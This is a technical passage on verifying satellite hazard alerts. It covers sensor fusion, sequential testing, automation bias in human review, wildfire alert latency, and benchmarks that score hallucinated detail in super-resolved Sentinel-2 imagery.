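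Berger and colleagues write that agreement between systems effectively eliminates false alarms, because the systems use different data and algorithms. This is convincing when a radar system agrees with an optical one. It is less convincing for DIST-ALERT, which they added in January 2026, because it uses images from Landsat and Sentinel-2, the same satellites that supply two of the other systems. The University of Maryland also helped to develop all three. A thin cloud that the software failed to mask could cause false alarms in two of them at once, so it helps to check which systems agreed.

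A fused network combines the data from several sensors into a single score, so it can use evidence too weak to count as a vote. If a small fire has a ratio of 300 in each of two independent sensors, neither alone brings the probability above about 3%, so neither would report it. Together they bring it to 91%. But an analyst with only one score can't tell which sensor supported it, or whether the network would have reported a fire from one of them alone. *deFOREST* (2025) instead uses a statistical method to detect tree loss, modeling how the combined optical and radar signal normally behaves and looking for departures from that. Saving a separate ratio for each sensor and multiplying them would also capture weak evidence, as long as the errors are independent, and would leave a record of what each sensor contributed.

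The fourth arrangement is known as tip and cue. In the design by Weissman, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*, a tip is an alert with a place, a time and a priority, and a cue is the order for a new image. For ships, the system predicts each position from the radio signals that ships broadcast, and raises a tip if the ship is too far from where it should be. The priority is

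α(1 − θ/φ) + (1 − α)·urgency

where φ is the prediction error, θ is the threshold for a tip and α sets the balance. If a ship is 20 km from its predicted position and the threshold is 5 km, the first bracket is 0.75. The scheduler then picks the orders and times that add up to the most value, given where the satellites will be.

This priority for a new image rises with how strange the ship's position is, not with how much the image would help. A second image may be unnecessary if the ship is certainly off course, but very useful if there is an even chance of a false alarm. For checking fabricated features, the priority should instead depend on how likely the new image is to change the decision.

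### When to stop looking

Instead of fixing the number of looks in advance, an analyst can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for this during the Second World War. The analyst first chooses two error rates: α, the chance of confirming a false alarm, and β, the chance of rejecting a real feature. These give two thresholds:

A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α)

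After each look, the analyst multiplies together all the likelihood ratios obtained so far. If the product reaches the upper threshold A, the analyst confirms the feature. If it falls to the lower threshold B, the analyst rejects the feature. If it is between the two, the analyst looks again.

A series of looks that reaches the upper threshold, and so ends in confirmation, is at least A times as probable for a real feature as for a false alarm. Real features are confirmed with probability 1 − β and false alarms with probability α, so 1 − β must be at least A times α. The same reasoning gives the lower threshold, B. The actual error rates can differ slightly from the chosen ones because the product usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it.

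With α = 1% and β = 5%, A is 95 and B is about 0.05. The table applies them to repeated looks by the second sensor in the wildfire example.

| Results so far | Product of the ratios | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmation | 80 | Look again |
| Two confirmations | 6,400 | Confirmed |
| One blank | 0.20 | Look again |
| Two blanks | 0.04 | Rejected |
| One of each | 16 | Look again |

A real fire would need 2.4 looks on average and a false alarm 2.1. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that if the looks are independent, no test with the same error rates needs fewer looks on average.

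The thresholds don't include the base rate. A pixel that the detector has flagged starts at odds of 1 to 10, so a product of 95 makes a fire about 91% probable. For a pixel picked at random, the same product makes a fire about 1% probable. An analyst who wants 99% certainty about a flagged pixel needs a product of about 980.

The assumption of independence is the weak point here too. A gas flare would produce a confirmation at every pass, and the product would grow 80-fold each time even though the later passes added no new evidence. The test also assumes that the answer stays the same between looks, but a fire can go out. Mixed results can continue for a long time, so the analyst needs a deadline for calling the result "undecided".

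Wageningen University's RADD alerts for tropical forest loss work much like this test, and researchers have checked them against other images. In *Forest disturbance alerts for the Congo Basin using Sentinel-1*, Reiche, Mullissa and colleagues (2021) explain that an alert starts when one radar image puts the probability that a pixel is no longer forest above 75%. Later images update the probability by Bayes' rule. The system issues an unconfirmed alert above 85% and a confirmed one above 97.5%, if the probability reaches that level within 90 days. For example, three images that each gave 80% on their own would take the probability from 80% to 94% and then 98%.

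Reiche and colleagues counted 488 of 500 sampled points with confirmed alerts as correct, or 97.6%. That count is somewhat generous because it includes 46 places where the forest had gone before the study period and 24 pixels on the edges of clearings that nobody could judge clearly. Where clouds hid the ground all year, the checkers had to rely on the same radar series that had produced the alert. Seven of the 12 errors were in swamp or savannah that the underlying forest map had wrongly included, so more radar passes would not have fixed them.

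The unconfirmed alerts were much less certain, with about 62% later confirmed (standard error 28 percentage points). Wageningen University & Research's user page, *RADD Forest Disturbance Alert*, still warns of false detections in swamp forest, where changes in moisture alter the radar signal.

### Rules for the design

A system should have three outputs: confirmed, rejected and undecided. With only the first two, it has to confirm or reject a feature even when it lacks evidence. The flood service gives no verdict for 69.9% of the world's land, including steep terrain, forests and cities. Floods are unlikely in these areas or the service's radar data can't show them reliably, so a blank over a town doesn't mean the town is dry. Wagner and colleagues rightly regard excluding cities as a safeguard, but they also point out that a larger excluded area hides more errors, because accuracy tests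 cover only the land outside it. A producer should therefore publish the share left undecided next to the accuracy.

Conformal prediction is one way to produce the third output. For a yes-or-no question, it can return "fire", "no fire" or both, and Singh and colleagues note that a producer can send uninformative answers to a person. EODC's *Ensemble algorithm*, a documentation page for the flood service, lists "unclassified" as a third result, but only for pixels where no algorithm supplied an input. When the algorithms disagree, the map still shows either "flood" or "no flood".

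The probability needed to call a feature "confirmed" depends on what action will follow. If leaving a fire alone is 20 times as bad as sending a crew to a false alarm, sending the crew is the better choice above a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. The detector's flag alone, at 9%, would justify sending a crew but not evacuating a town.

The original measurement should be kept with the output at every stage so that a reviewer can repeat the residual test and see whether two apparently separate checks used the same image.

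Each check should be run without the conclusions of the others. If the second sensor's software is given the detector's report of a fire, it may accept a weak signal it would otherwise have ignored, and the chance of confirming a false alarm could rise from 1% towards 20%. In the design by Weissman and colleagues, a language model's report on one image can trigger an order for the next. That order should contain only a place and a time, because including the model's description would tell whoever analyses the new image what to find.

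The system also needs a rule for missing sensors. If cloud blocked a sensor's view or the sensor hasn't passed over yet, its ratio is 1 and the flagged pixel stays at 9%. If the software instead records that the sensor looked and found no fire, the probability drops to 2%, and the system may discard a real fire because of the weather. The flood service has written rules for missing results. Wagner and colleagues explain that when only two algorithms are available, the service accepts their result if they agree. If they disagree, it uses the one with the higher likelihood, and an exact tie counts as flooded. If only one algorithm is available, the service uses its result. EODC's page gives a different rule, under which any one-to-one split counts as not flooded, so a user would need to know which version of the software made the map.

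### The person who reviews the result

A human review is one more check with a likelihood ratio. A reviewer who accepts 90% of the fires and 10% of the false alarms has a ratio of 9, which would raise the probability of a real fire from the detector's 9% to 48%. A reviewer who accepts everything the detector flags has a ratio of 1, so the review delays the decision without changing the probability.

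Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured it in 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 young members of the public. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

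| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages are shares of all such trials. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. They suggest that military training may explain the difference. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, but adjusting for this did not remove the gap. If satellite analysts behaved similarly, they would reject many real features and accept some false ones. However, some participants may simply have been sure of their first answer, and the experiment could not test whether people overlook things the AI fails to flag.

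It is unclear how far such results apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Most of the clear cases involved paid online participants with no stake in the task, or experts working outside their normal jobs. The evidence was much weaker for experts doing their own jobs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists, describes conflicting findings on whether time pressure makes the bias worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. None of these works tested satellite analysts.

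The most practical remedy is to have the reviewer decide first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI system if they commit to an answer before seeing its recommendation. It also cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, unless checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer could therefore start with the original image and the location, write down a judgement, and only then open the sharpened image and the detector's result. Bayes' rule should use this first judgement, because one that changed after the reviewer saw the detector's result is no longer separate evidence.

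The flood service used a similar procedure to test its maps. Trained interpreters labelled tens of thousands of points, each several times, without knowing what the map showed there. But they worked mainly from the same Sentinel-1 images as the algorithms, so both could have mistaken a patch of smooth sand for water.

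## Fitting the checks into the time available

Latency is the time from the sensor's observation to the delivery of a result. For people near a fire, the delay starts earlier, because they must wait for a satellite to pass over, and ends later if they want confirmation. The full delay has seven parts: waiting for a satellite, taking the image, computing on board, sending the data down, processing it on the ground, making a second observation, and human review. A one-minute check adds little to the total if another part takes hours.

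### A ten-minute target for wildfire alerts

OroraTech, a company in Munich, uses nine satellites to detect fires in thermal images with 200 m pixels. The company aims to send an alert less than ten minutes after a satellite passes over, according to Rötzer and colleagues. To save time, each satellite runs the fire detector onboard, on a small processor limited to 10 watts.

The software cuts each scene into tiles of 224 by 224 pixels and processes them in batches of eight. Scenes in the company's dataset average about 83 tiles, or eleven batches.

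| Detector | Time per batch | Time per scene | Size | Average precision | Event F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 65 ms | 0.7 s | 0.52 MB | 0.640 | 0.69 |
| Most accurate | 141 ms | 1.6 s | 0.91 MB | 0.699 | 0.744 |

Average precision measures how well the detector ranks fire pixels above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.0001 here because so few pixels contain fire. Event F1 counts each connected group of fire pixels as one fire and combines recall with precision. A detector that found 69% of the fires and was right in 69% of its reports would score 0.69.

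The more accurate detector takes less than one extra second per scene, or about 0.1% of the ten minutes. It seems the better choice unless power is short or scenes are queuing up.

The system also skips calibration, which converts the sensor's raw counts into physical units. Rötzer and colleagues accept the extra noise and sensor artefacts that result, and one of their scenes has visible stripes. Skipping calibration also makes alerts harder to check. The software scales each scene by its own range of values, so the same scaled value can mean different temperatures in different scenes. From that value alone, an analyst can't tell whether a pixel is 8 or 100 kelvin too warm, which they need to know to predict what a second sensor should see.

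Calibration doesn't have to delay the alert. The satellite could send the raw counts from around the hot pixel together with the sensor's settings at that moment, and software on the ground could calibrate those few pixels afterwards.

The on-board processor also lacks the memory to keep earlier images, so the detector treats every pass separately. It can't detect that the same pixel was hot yesterday and the day before, which would suggest a factory or a gas flare, so that check also has to happen on the ground.

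### Where the hours go

The ten minutes begin when a satellite passes over, but a fire may have been burning for hours by then. Rötzer and colleagues estimate that satellites pass over fire-prone regions about twice a day. If the passes were 12 hours apart, a fire that started at a random time would burn for six hours on average before the next one. If both passes came on the same afternoon, 90 minutes apart, the average would be over ten hours, because most fires would start in the long gap before the next day's passes.

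Sending the data down can also take longer than computing. Stanisic, Gravara and colleagues (2026), in *STLT*, modelled a fire-watching satellite that takes a large image every 30 seconds and can reach its ground station for 5 minutes in each 90-minute orbit. If it sends raw images, only about 3 out of 170 (1.8%) reach the ground in each orbit. Running a neural network on board and sending its smaller output raises the share to as much as 99.4%. Stopping the network partway and sending its intermediate output can be worse than sending the raw image, because some layers produce more data than the original image.

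A satellite that detects a fire between ground contacts would have to wait about 42 minutes on average for the next contact to report it. Meeting a ten-minute target therefore requires more ground stations or a relay through other satellites.

On-board processing makes detections harder to verify because they reach the ground without the images they came from. The modelled satellite also discards any data it hasn't sent by the end of a contact, so an analyst who asks for the original an hour later may find that it no longer exists. A better design would attach a small crop of original pixels to every alert. A crop of 200 by 200 pixels, with three four-byte values per pixel, is about 0.5 MB and would take 0.2 seconds to send at the modelled speed of 20 megabits per second.

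Human review can take longer still. US fire agencies map large fires from aircraft with infrared sensors, and trained staff mark the edge of the fire in the images. *Real-Time Wildfire Localization on the NASA Autonomous Modular Sensor using Deep Learning* (Ravan, Malek and colleagues, 2026) reports that response teams often act on this information up to 12 hours after the flight. Most flights are at night and the maps are due before the morning briefing, so part of that delay probably comes from the schedule. Ravan and colleagues built a neural network to mark the fire in real time and tested it on a simulated image feed. Its recall was 84%, and they propose using it alongside people at first.

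The table adds up the delay for a hypothetical fire, assuming passes are 12 hours apart, the alert just meets the ten-minute target, a reviewer takes ten minutes, and the next pass provides the second look.

| Part of the delay | Time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the first satellite | 6 hours on average |
| Computing on board | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Taking the image, sending data and processing on the ground | Just under 10 minutes |
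| Human review | 10 minutes |
| Waiting for the next satellite | 11 hours 40 minutes |
| Processing the second image | 10 minutes |

Waiting for satellites takes up 97% of the total of about 18 hours. Removing the human review would send the alert ten minutes sooner but leave the total unchanged, because the next satellite pass would come no earlier.

Checks for other hazards take up the time differently. A storm 300 km wide covers more than a hundred pixels even in the coarse images from weather satellites that stay above one place, so analysts don't need to wait for a satellite in low orbit to see it. Floods often come with cloud, so radar is the natural choice, and waiting for the next radar pass is likely to take up the largest share of the time.

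### Sharpening with uncertainty is slow

Comparing an output with the original measurement takes seconds once the file is available, but estimating uncertainty by running a diffusion model many times takes much longer.

LDSR-S2, the model that sharpens Sentinel-2 images to 2.5 m, works on compressed images to save time. A slide in *Super-Resolution of Multispectral Sentinel-2 Imagery with Latent Diffusion Models* (Donike, Aybar and colleagues, 2024) lists about 16 hours for this approach and about 11 weeks for diffusion on full-size images. The slide doesn't state the area or the hardware, so the ratio of roughly 115 to 1 is more informative than the hours. If 16 hours is the time for one run, an uncertainty map would take about one to two weeks, because Donike and colleagues report that it needs 10 to 20 times more computing.

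One way to get a faster substitute is distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). *SlimDiffSR* (Wang, Hu and Sun, 2026) uses distillation to build a model that sharpens an image in one step, and times it against other models on an RTX 3090 graphics card. The last column of the table assumes that the paper's 512-pixel image is the sharpened output. Covering a whole Sentinel-2 tile, which is 110 km wide, at 2.5 m per pixel would take about 7,400 of these images.

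| Model | One 512 by 512 image | Whole tile on one card |
|---|---|---|
| DiffBIR, many steps | 8.6 s | 18 hours |
| S3Diff, one step | 0.74 s | 1.5 hours |
| SlimDiffSR, one step and a much smaller network | 0.037 s | 5 minutes |

The student model's images were also closer to the true images than DiffBIR's (24.1 against 21.6 decibels). Two methods without diffusion scored higher, at about 26 decibels, but their images were blurrier. In one example, DiffBIR drew curved field boundaries that did not match the real ones.

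The fast student model has no tested uncertainty estimate. Its teacher uses an uncertainty map to set how strongly it regenerates each part of an image, but the student doesn't. Wang and colleagues show some of the teacher's maps, in which dense and textured areas usually have higher uncertainty, but they don't compare the maps with actual errors.

On real Sentinel-2 images, the results were scored only by how good they looked. Invented texture can raise such scores. In a test with known originals, a version trained without a teacher scored higher on one of these measures (57.7 against 55.5) even though it was further from the originals. Speed remains a problem for diffusion models in general. *SpatialSR* (2026), from November, reports that they still take more computation to run than other sharpening methods.

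An analyst who doubts one building needs to process only the part of the tile that contains it. Twenty runs of a model as slow as DiffBIR on a single 512-pixel image would take about three minutes. The analyst could therefore sharpen the whole tile with a fast model and run a slow one repeatedly on only the doubtful places. If the building appears in none of the slow model's 20 images, that is a reason to doubt it, but even a building that appears in all 20 could be fabricated, because the two models may share a bias.

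### Why the second look is late

Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) point out in *Clockwork* that a satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.6 km per second and circles the Earth in roughly 95 minutes, so it stays above a fire for only a few minutes. When the alert arrives ten minutes later, the satellite is more than 4,000 km away. They simulated a network of satellites that share the computing, and in 81% of cases it could deliver a result within 0.3 seconds of taking an image. That speed helps only if one of the satellites is already above the fire.

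For a small fire, the earliest follow-up image is the least informative. It comes from a geostationary satellite, which stays above the same point on the equator and can take a new image soon after an alert. But these satellites' pixels are 2 to 3 km wide, according to Rötzer and colleagues, and the 400 m² fire in the earlier example had an 85% chance of leaving no sign in a 2 km pixel.

Cloud lengthens the wait for a sharper image. Suppose a satellite returns every five days and each pass has a 60% chance of cloud, independently of the others. The first pass comes after 2.5 days on average. On average, 1.5 cloudy passes precede a clear one, and each adds five days, so the average wait for a clear image is ten days. The wait could be much longer in a rainy season, when a cloudy pass is more likely to be followed by another.

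For wildfires, an aircraft may be the best way to get a second look. Ravan and colleagues explain that response teams favour aircraft because they can direct and time the flights as needed. The infrared scanners on US fire-mapping aircraft cover roughly 400 to 1,600 km² an hour, with much finer pixels than most fire-detecting satellites.

### Satellites that redirect themselves

A satellite can also take a second look during the same pass. In dynamic targeting, it first photographs the ground ahead and then uses what it finds to aim a better image from overhead. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft*, calculated that tilting the camera 40 to 50 degrees forward from an altitude of 500 km leaves 60 to 90 seconds. In that time, the satellite has to:

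1. take the first image and move it from the camera to the processor;
2. analyse it;
3. convert the result into a direction and camera settings;
4. turn towards the target;
5. take the second image.

CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, so the whole satellite has to turn between images. Moving an image to the processor normally takes minutes, so the team planned to transfer only some of the pixels or wavelength bands. The satellite could also begin turning before the analysis was complete.

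The first flight test was in mid-July 2025. The process took less than 90 seconds without human involvement, according to *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) says the test demonstrated cloud avoidance. The Japanese satellite GOSAT-2 already does this routinely. Avoiding cloud makes a useful second image more likely, but it is easier than confirming a doubtful feature.

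Two images taken by one camera from different angles could help OroraTech's system with its false alarms from sunglint, though they are not fully separate evidence. If a bright spot disappears when the view changes by 45 degrees, it was probably a reflection, whereas a gas flare would appear in both images. CogniSAT-6 is poorly suited to finding fires because its camera records only visible and near-infrared light. NASA JPL warns that, without longer wavelengths, software can confuse fires with the sharp rise in vegetation's reflectance just beyond red light.

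Most satellites can't do this. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* notes that sensors able to turn this quickly are rare.

The alternative is for one satellite to direct another. NASA's Federated Autonomous Measurement project (FAME) is building software that lets satellites from different operators request images from one another. *FAME*, an overview from NASA ESTO, which funds the project, describes a network of dozens of satellites with no central controller. Ubotica, which supplies on-board computing, says follow-up satellites will turn and take images "within minutes", without an analyst.

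The published dates for the first flights differ slightly. NASA JPL planned to have the software on seven satellites by spring 2026 and on 20 by late 2027, with a stretch goal of 60 by summer 2028. Ubotica expected to start with six in summer 2026, and Loft Orbital's *Loft Selected by NASA JPL to Deploy AI Software* gives June 2026 for the first flights on Loft's satellites. None of the three sources gives a measured time between one satellite's detection and another's image, so the 2025 tests remain the stronger evidence.

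A response within minutes also requires a suitable satellite nearby. If nine satellites pass over a place about twice a day, 60 similar ones would pass about 13 times a day, or once every 1.8 hours on average. FAME's satellites will differ from OroraTech's, and some can point sideways to reach more places. But even with 60, many second looks will probably take an hour or more.

### Whether to wait

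Suppose a second look would settle the matter. If the fire is real, waiting for the second look causes a loss from delay. If it isn't, alerting immediately causes the cost of a false alarm. With p as the probability that the fire is real, it is better to alert now if

p × loss from delay > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

The table uses a loss of 20 and a cost of 5. Its probabilities come from the earlier wildfire example and are 29% for a flag that a second sensor confirmed despite a shared failure, and 9% for the detector's flag alone.

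| Chance of fire | Expected loss from waiting | Expected cost of alerting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 5.8 | 3.55 | Alert now |
| 9% | 1.8 | 4.55 | Wait |

The two choices are equally good at 5/(20 + 5), or 20%. This is higher than the earlier 5% threshold for sending a crew, partly because the alternative there was leaving the fire alone, while here it is only responding later.

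If the loss from waiting grows by 2 every hour, it reaches 20 after ten hours. At 29%, waiting is better only if the second look will arrive within about six hours. At 9%, it is worth waiting up to 25 hours. Missile warning involves the same trade-off over minutes instead of hours.

The chance of cloud can change whether an analyst should alert now or wait for the next pass. If the next pass is five hours away and certain to be clear, the loss from delay is 10 and the threshold for alerting is 33%, so an analyst who puts the chance of fire at 29% should wait. If each pass instead has a 50% chance of cloud and later passes are 12 hours apart, the expected wait rises to 17 hours and the expected loss to 34. The threshold drops to 13%, so the same analyst should alert now. Waiting is also less attractive if the second look might miss a real fire.

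Marking an alert as provisional reduces the harm from being wrong, because people can make a smaller response than a full deployment. Suppose a provisional alert asks a fire lookout to check a hillside. This loses 1 unit if there is no fire and avoids 12 of the 20 units of loss if there is one. The threshold for sending the alert is then a 1/13 chance of fire, or about 8%, so a flag with a 9% chance qualifies. But about ten in eleven alerts at 9% would be false, and lookouts would probably start to ignore them. If quick checks can remove most of the false alarms, it is better to run them first, because at a loss of 2 units an hour, five minutes of checking adds only 0.17 units to the loss from a real fire.

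### A plan by the minute

The hypothetical plan below combines these figures for a remote forest. It assumes that 80% of real fires and 20% of false alarms pass both the ground checks and human review, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The supposed fire covers 400 m², and the aircraft is as reliable as the second sensor in the earlier wildfire example.

| Minutes after the overpass | Step | Chance of fire |
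|---|---|---|
| 0 | The satellite records the scene, and its detector flags a hot pixel within two seconds | 9% |
| 1 | The satellite sends the position, time, detector score and a crop of raw counts through a relay | 9% |
| 3 | Ground software calibrates the crop, checks the angle of the sun and looks for known flares and factories at that position | Not yet updated |
| 5 | A reviewer examines the crop without seeing the detector's score | 29% if it passes both checks, 2.5% if not |
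| 8 | The system sends a provisional alert at 29%, or drops the flag at 2.5% | 29% for the alert |
| 20 | A new geostationary image arrives | 94% if it shows heat, 25% if not |
| 90 | An aircraft with a thermal sensor reaches the site after a blank geostationary image | 96% if it finds heat, 6% if not |

The provisional alert should give the position and its margin of error, the time of the image, the 29% chance of fire, the checks already done and the time of the next update. Because 29% is above the 20% threshold, a crew sets out while the alert is still provisional. In this forest the crew needs two hours to arrive, so it can turn back if the aircraft finds nothing.

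If the geostationary image at minute 20 shows no heat, the chance of fire falls only from 29% to 25%, which is too small a drop to justify withdrawing the alert. If the image shows heat, a fire is likely, but the aircraft is still needed to locate it within the 2 km pixel. At minute 90, the controller confirms the alert if the chance of fire is 96%, or withdraws it if the chance is 6%, which is below the threshold for even a provisional alert.

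If the aircraft can't fly, the chance of fire stays at 25%. The controller should keep the alert provisional and give a new time for the next check, because no one has checked since the geostationary image was taken. If the controller withdraws the alert, they should tell everyone who received it and give the reason, such as "aircraft found no heat at 15:40", so that a lookout who can see smoke knows to object.

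## Testing a verification system before relying on it

The wildfire plan assumes that 80% of real fires and 20% of false alarms pass its checks. Before relying on such a plan, an agency would have to measure those rates on cases where it knows what was on the ground, with enough cases to support the accuracy it claims.

### Where the truth comes from

For sharpened images, the reference that takes the least work is a sharper image of the same place, because one image covers thousands of buildings and fields. In *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Optical Remote Sensing Image Super-Resolution*, Aybar, Montero and colleagues (2024) matched Sentinel-2 scenes with images from NAIP, a US programme of aerial photography, and from the SPOT and VENµS satellites. They kept only pairs from the same day, discarded cloudy ones, aligned each pair using landmarks that software found in both images, and inspected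 the remaining pairs by hand.

The same-day rule matters because fabrications may be rarer than real changes. Suppose a network fabricates a building in one patch in 1,000, but a real building has gone up in one patch in 100 since the reference image was taken. About ten out of eleven apparent fabrications would then be real buildings. Retnanto and colleagues accepted gaps of up to two years, so some of the "hallucinations" in their Hanoi results could be real construction.

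Misalignment makes one real feature look like two errors, a fabrication and an omission, as with the road drawn 5 m out of place. Searching for the best-fitting shift, as *MuS2* does, reduces this problem. *Cross-sensor super-resolution of irregularly sampled Sentinel-2 time series* (2024) tries 49 positions of the reference image, over a range of 15 m in each direction. However, the search also hides any shift that the network itself introduced, and a single shift can't correct both a hillside and the valley below it if the hillside is further out of place.

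A reference can also limit the conditions a test covers. NAIP aircraft fly when trees are in leaf and there is no snow, so a network that passes every test against NAIP may still fail in winter.

Field visits can settle questions that no image can, such as whether a pale strip is a track or a buried pipeline. They are slow, and the site may change before the crew arrives. If crews visit only places the system flagged, they will find its false alarms but not the features it missed, so they should also visit randomly chosen places it didn't flag.

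A tester who plants errors, as Kim and colleagues did in *HalluGen*, knows for certain which features are false and can make as many cases as needed. The test also needs errors that networks made on their own, in case the system has learned to recognise traces left by the planting process.

### How OpenSR-test sorts added detail

Aybar and colleagues used their image pairs to build a benchmark called OpenSR-test. It compares three versions of each pixel: the network's output, the sharp reference, and the original image enlarged by simple interpolation. After correcting the output's overall brightness and alignment, the software calculates two relative distances:

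d_om = |output − enlarged input| / |reference − enlarged input|

d_im = |output − reference| / |reference − enlarged input|

If d_om is small, the network has added little. If d_im is small, the output is close to the truth. Three scores follow:

H = d_im + d_om − 1

omission = d_om + d_im(1 − e^(−0.8H))

improvement = d_im + d_om(1 − e^(−0.8H))

hallucination = e^(−0.4 · d_im · d_om)

The lowest score determines the pixel's category. H is zero when the output lies between the enlarged input and the reference, and it grows as the output moves away from both. Aybar and colleagues chose the constants 0.8 and 0.4 to match the consensus of three experts.

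The table applies the formulas to single 2.5 m cells in one band, using reflectances like those in the shed example.

| Case | Enlarged input | Reference | Output | Omission | Improvement | Hallucination | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real roof, mostly recovered | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.94 | Improvement |
| Real roof, left out | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | Omission |
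| Roof drawn on bare soil | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 15 | 15 | 0.00 | Hallucination |
| Slight error on bare soil | 0.160 | 0.161 | 0.163 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.09 | Hallucination |

The last two cases get the same label, although one is a false roof and the other is an error of 0.002 that nobody would see. This happens because the formulas divide by the difference between the enlarged input and the reference, which is tiny over plain ground. A tester should therefore check where the hallucinated pixels are before drawing conclusions from how many there are.

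A poor reference also inflates the hallucination score. All three networks that Aybar and colleagues tested scored worse against VENµS than against the other two sources. The VENµS images were smoother than their stated 5 m resolution implied, so an output with correct fine detail could differ greatly from both the input and the reference.

### One error traded for another

DiffFuSR is a diffusion model from the Norwegian Computing Center that sharpens Sentinel-2 images to 2.5 m. In their slides *DiffFuSR*, Sarmad, Kampffmeyer and Salberg (2025) compare its OpenSR-test results with those of LDSR-S2. DiffFuSR scored 0.458 for hallucination and 0.354 for omission, while LDSR-S2 scored 0.34 and 0.46. These scores are shares of the same whole, so DiffFuSR left out less real detail than LDSR-S2 but added more false detail.

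The shares depend heavily on how the benchmark measures distance. It can compare pixel values or features that a pretrained network extracts from the images. CLIP features come from a network trained to match pictures with captions, and LPIPS uses features chosen to reflect how similar two images look to people. The paper on DiffFuSR gives results for all three measures. It lists a model called "opensrmodel" whose scores nearly match those of LDSR-S2 on the slides, and the table below treats the two as the same.

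| Distance | Model | Hallucination | Omission | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | DiffFuSR | 0.458 | 0.354 | 0.188 |
| Pixel values | LDSR-S2 | 0.343 | 0.459 | 0.198 |
| CLIP | DiffFuSR | 0.288 | 0.336 | 0.376 |
| CLIP | LDSR-S2 | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.202 |
| LPIPS | DiffFuSR | 0.115 | 0.347 | 0.538 |
| LPIPS | LDSR-S2 | 0.064 | 0.669 | 0.267 |

DiffFuSR's hallucination score for the same images is 0.458 by one measure and 0.115 by another, so the higher score doesn't mean that nearly half of what it generates is fabricated. The ranking of the two models is more stable than the scores, because DiffFuSR hallucinates more and omits less than the other model by every measure.

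The paper's abstract says that DiffFuSR suppresses hallucinations better than existing models. It does outperform some, such as Satlas, which had a hallucination score of 0.800 on pixel values, but not LDSR-S2 or SuperImage (0.203 for SuperImage). SuperImage got its low hallucination score by omitting a lot, with an omission score of 0.629. Satlas had the lowest omission score (0.107) but produced severe artefacts. Sarmad and colleagues rightly warn against judging a model by a single metric.

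Which error is worse depends on whether the image will be checked again. Later checks in a cascade can remove a false building but can't restore a missing one, so DiffFuSR may suit the first stage better. LDSR-S2 may be safer when there are no later checks.

### Scoring the map instead of the image

Another approach is to test whether the sharpened image helps with a task. Retnanto and colleagues trained a land-cover classifier on real 2.5 m images of Hanoi, then gave it the output of several sharpening methods. With real images, the classifier's maps had an overlap score of 0.663. In the table, higher is better for map overlap and accuracy (a comparison of pixel values, in decibels), and lower is better in the last three columns.

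| Input to the classifier | Map overlap | Accuracy (dB) | Hallucination | Omission | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged Sentinel-2 image | 0.278 | 16.0 | 0.236 | 0.572 | 0.547 |
| HighResNet | 0.387 | 17.0 | 0.270 | 0.388 | 0.490 |
| Swin2SR | 0.489 | 16.4 | 0.299 | 0.377 | 0.470 |
| ESRGAN | 0.493 | 16.6 | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.459 |
| SEN4x | 0.516 | 16.7 | 0.286 | 0.331 | 0.444 |

Someone choosing by the hallucination score would pick the enlarged image, which produced the worst map, while accuracy would lead them to HighResNet, which produced the second worst. The omission score and LPIPS both rank all five correctly, although a variant of SEN4x that isn't in the table doesn't quite fit the order on either measure.

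The hallucination score can still be useful, because an image with false details can produce a good map. If a network added houses to a few vacant plots in a dense district, the overlap score would barely change. The result also covers only one city and one task. The classifier had trained only on sharp images, so unfamiliarity may explain some of its trouble with blurry ones.

GeoSR-Bench largely removes that last problem by retraining the mapping models on each sharpening network's output. Li, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, built it from about 36,000 locations. It covers two kinds of sharpening, from 500 m to 30 m and from 10 m to 0.6 m, with five mapping tasks for each. Nine sharpening networks, three mapping models and ten tasks make 270 combinations.

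In the 10 m task, the mapping model that did best on plain Sentinel-2 images gained little from sharpening. Its F1 score for buildings was 0.50 with plain images, 0.51 with the best sharpened ones and 0.82 with real aerial photographs. For roads, the scores were 0.64, 0.69 and 0.87. Another mapping model improved much more on buildings, from 0.12 to 0.46, but still did worse than the first model did without sharpening. Some sharpening networks made the maps worse. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks added incorrect detail, because retraining should have let the mapping models adapt to texture that was only unfamiliar.

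They also found image-quality scores were a poor guide to choosing between good networks. Among the three best networks for a given task, the correlation between these scores and map quality was often weak or negative. Including the worst networks often raised the correlation for the traditional scores, because a network that fails badly scores low on everything. A tester who reports one correlation across good and bad networks could therefore make a weak measure look useful.

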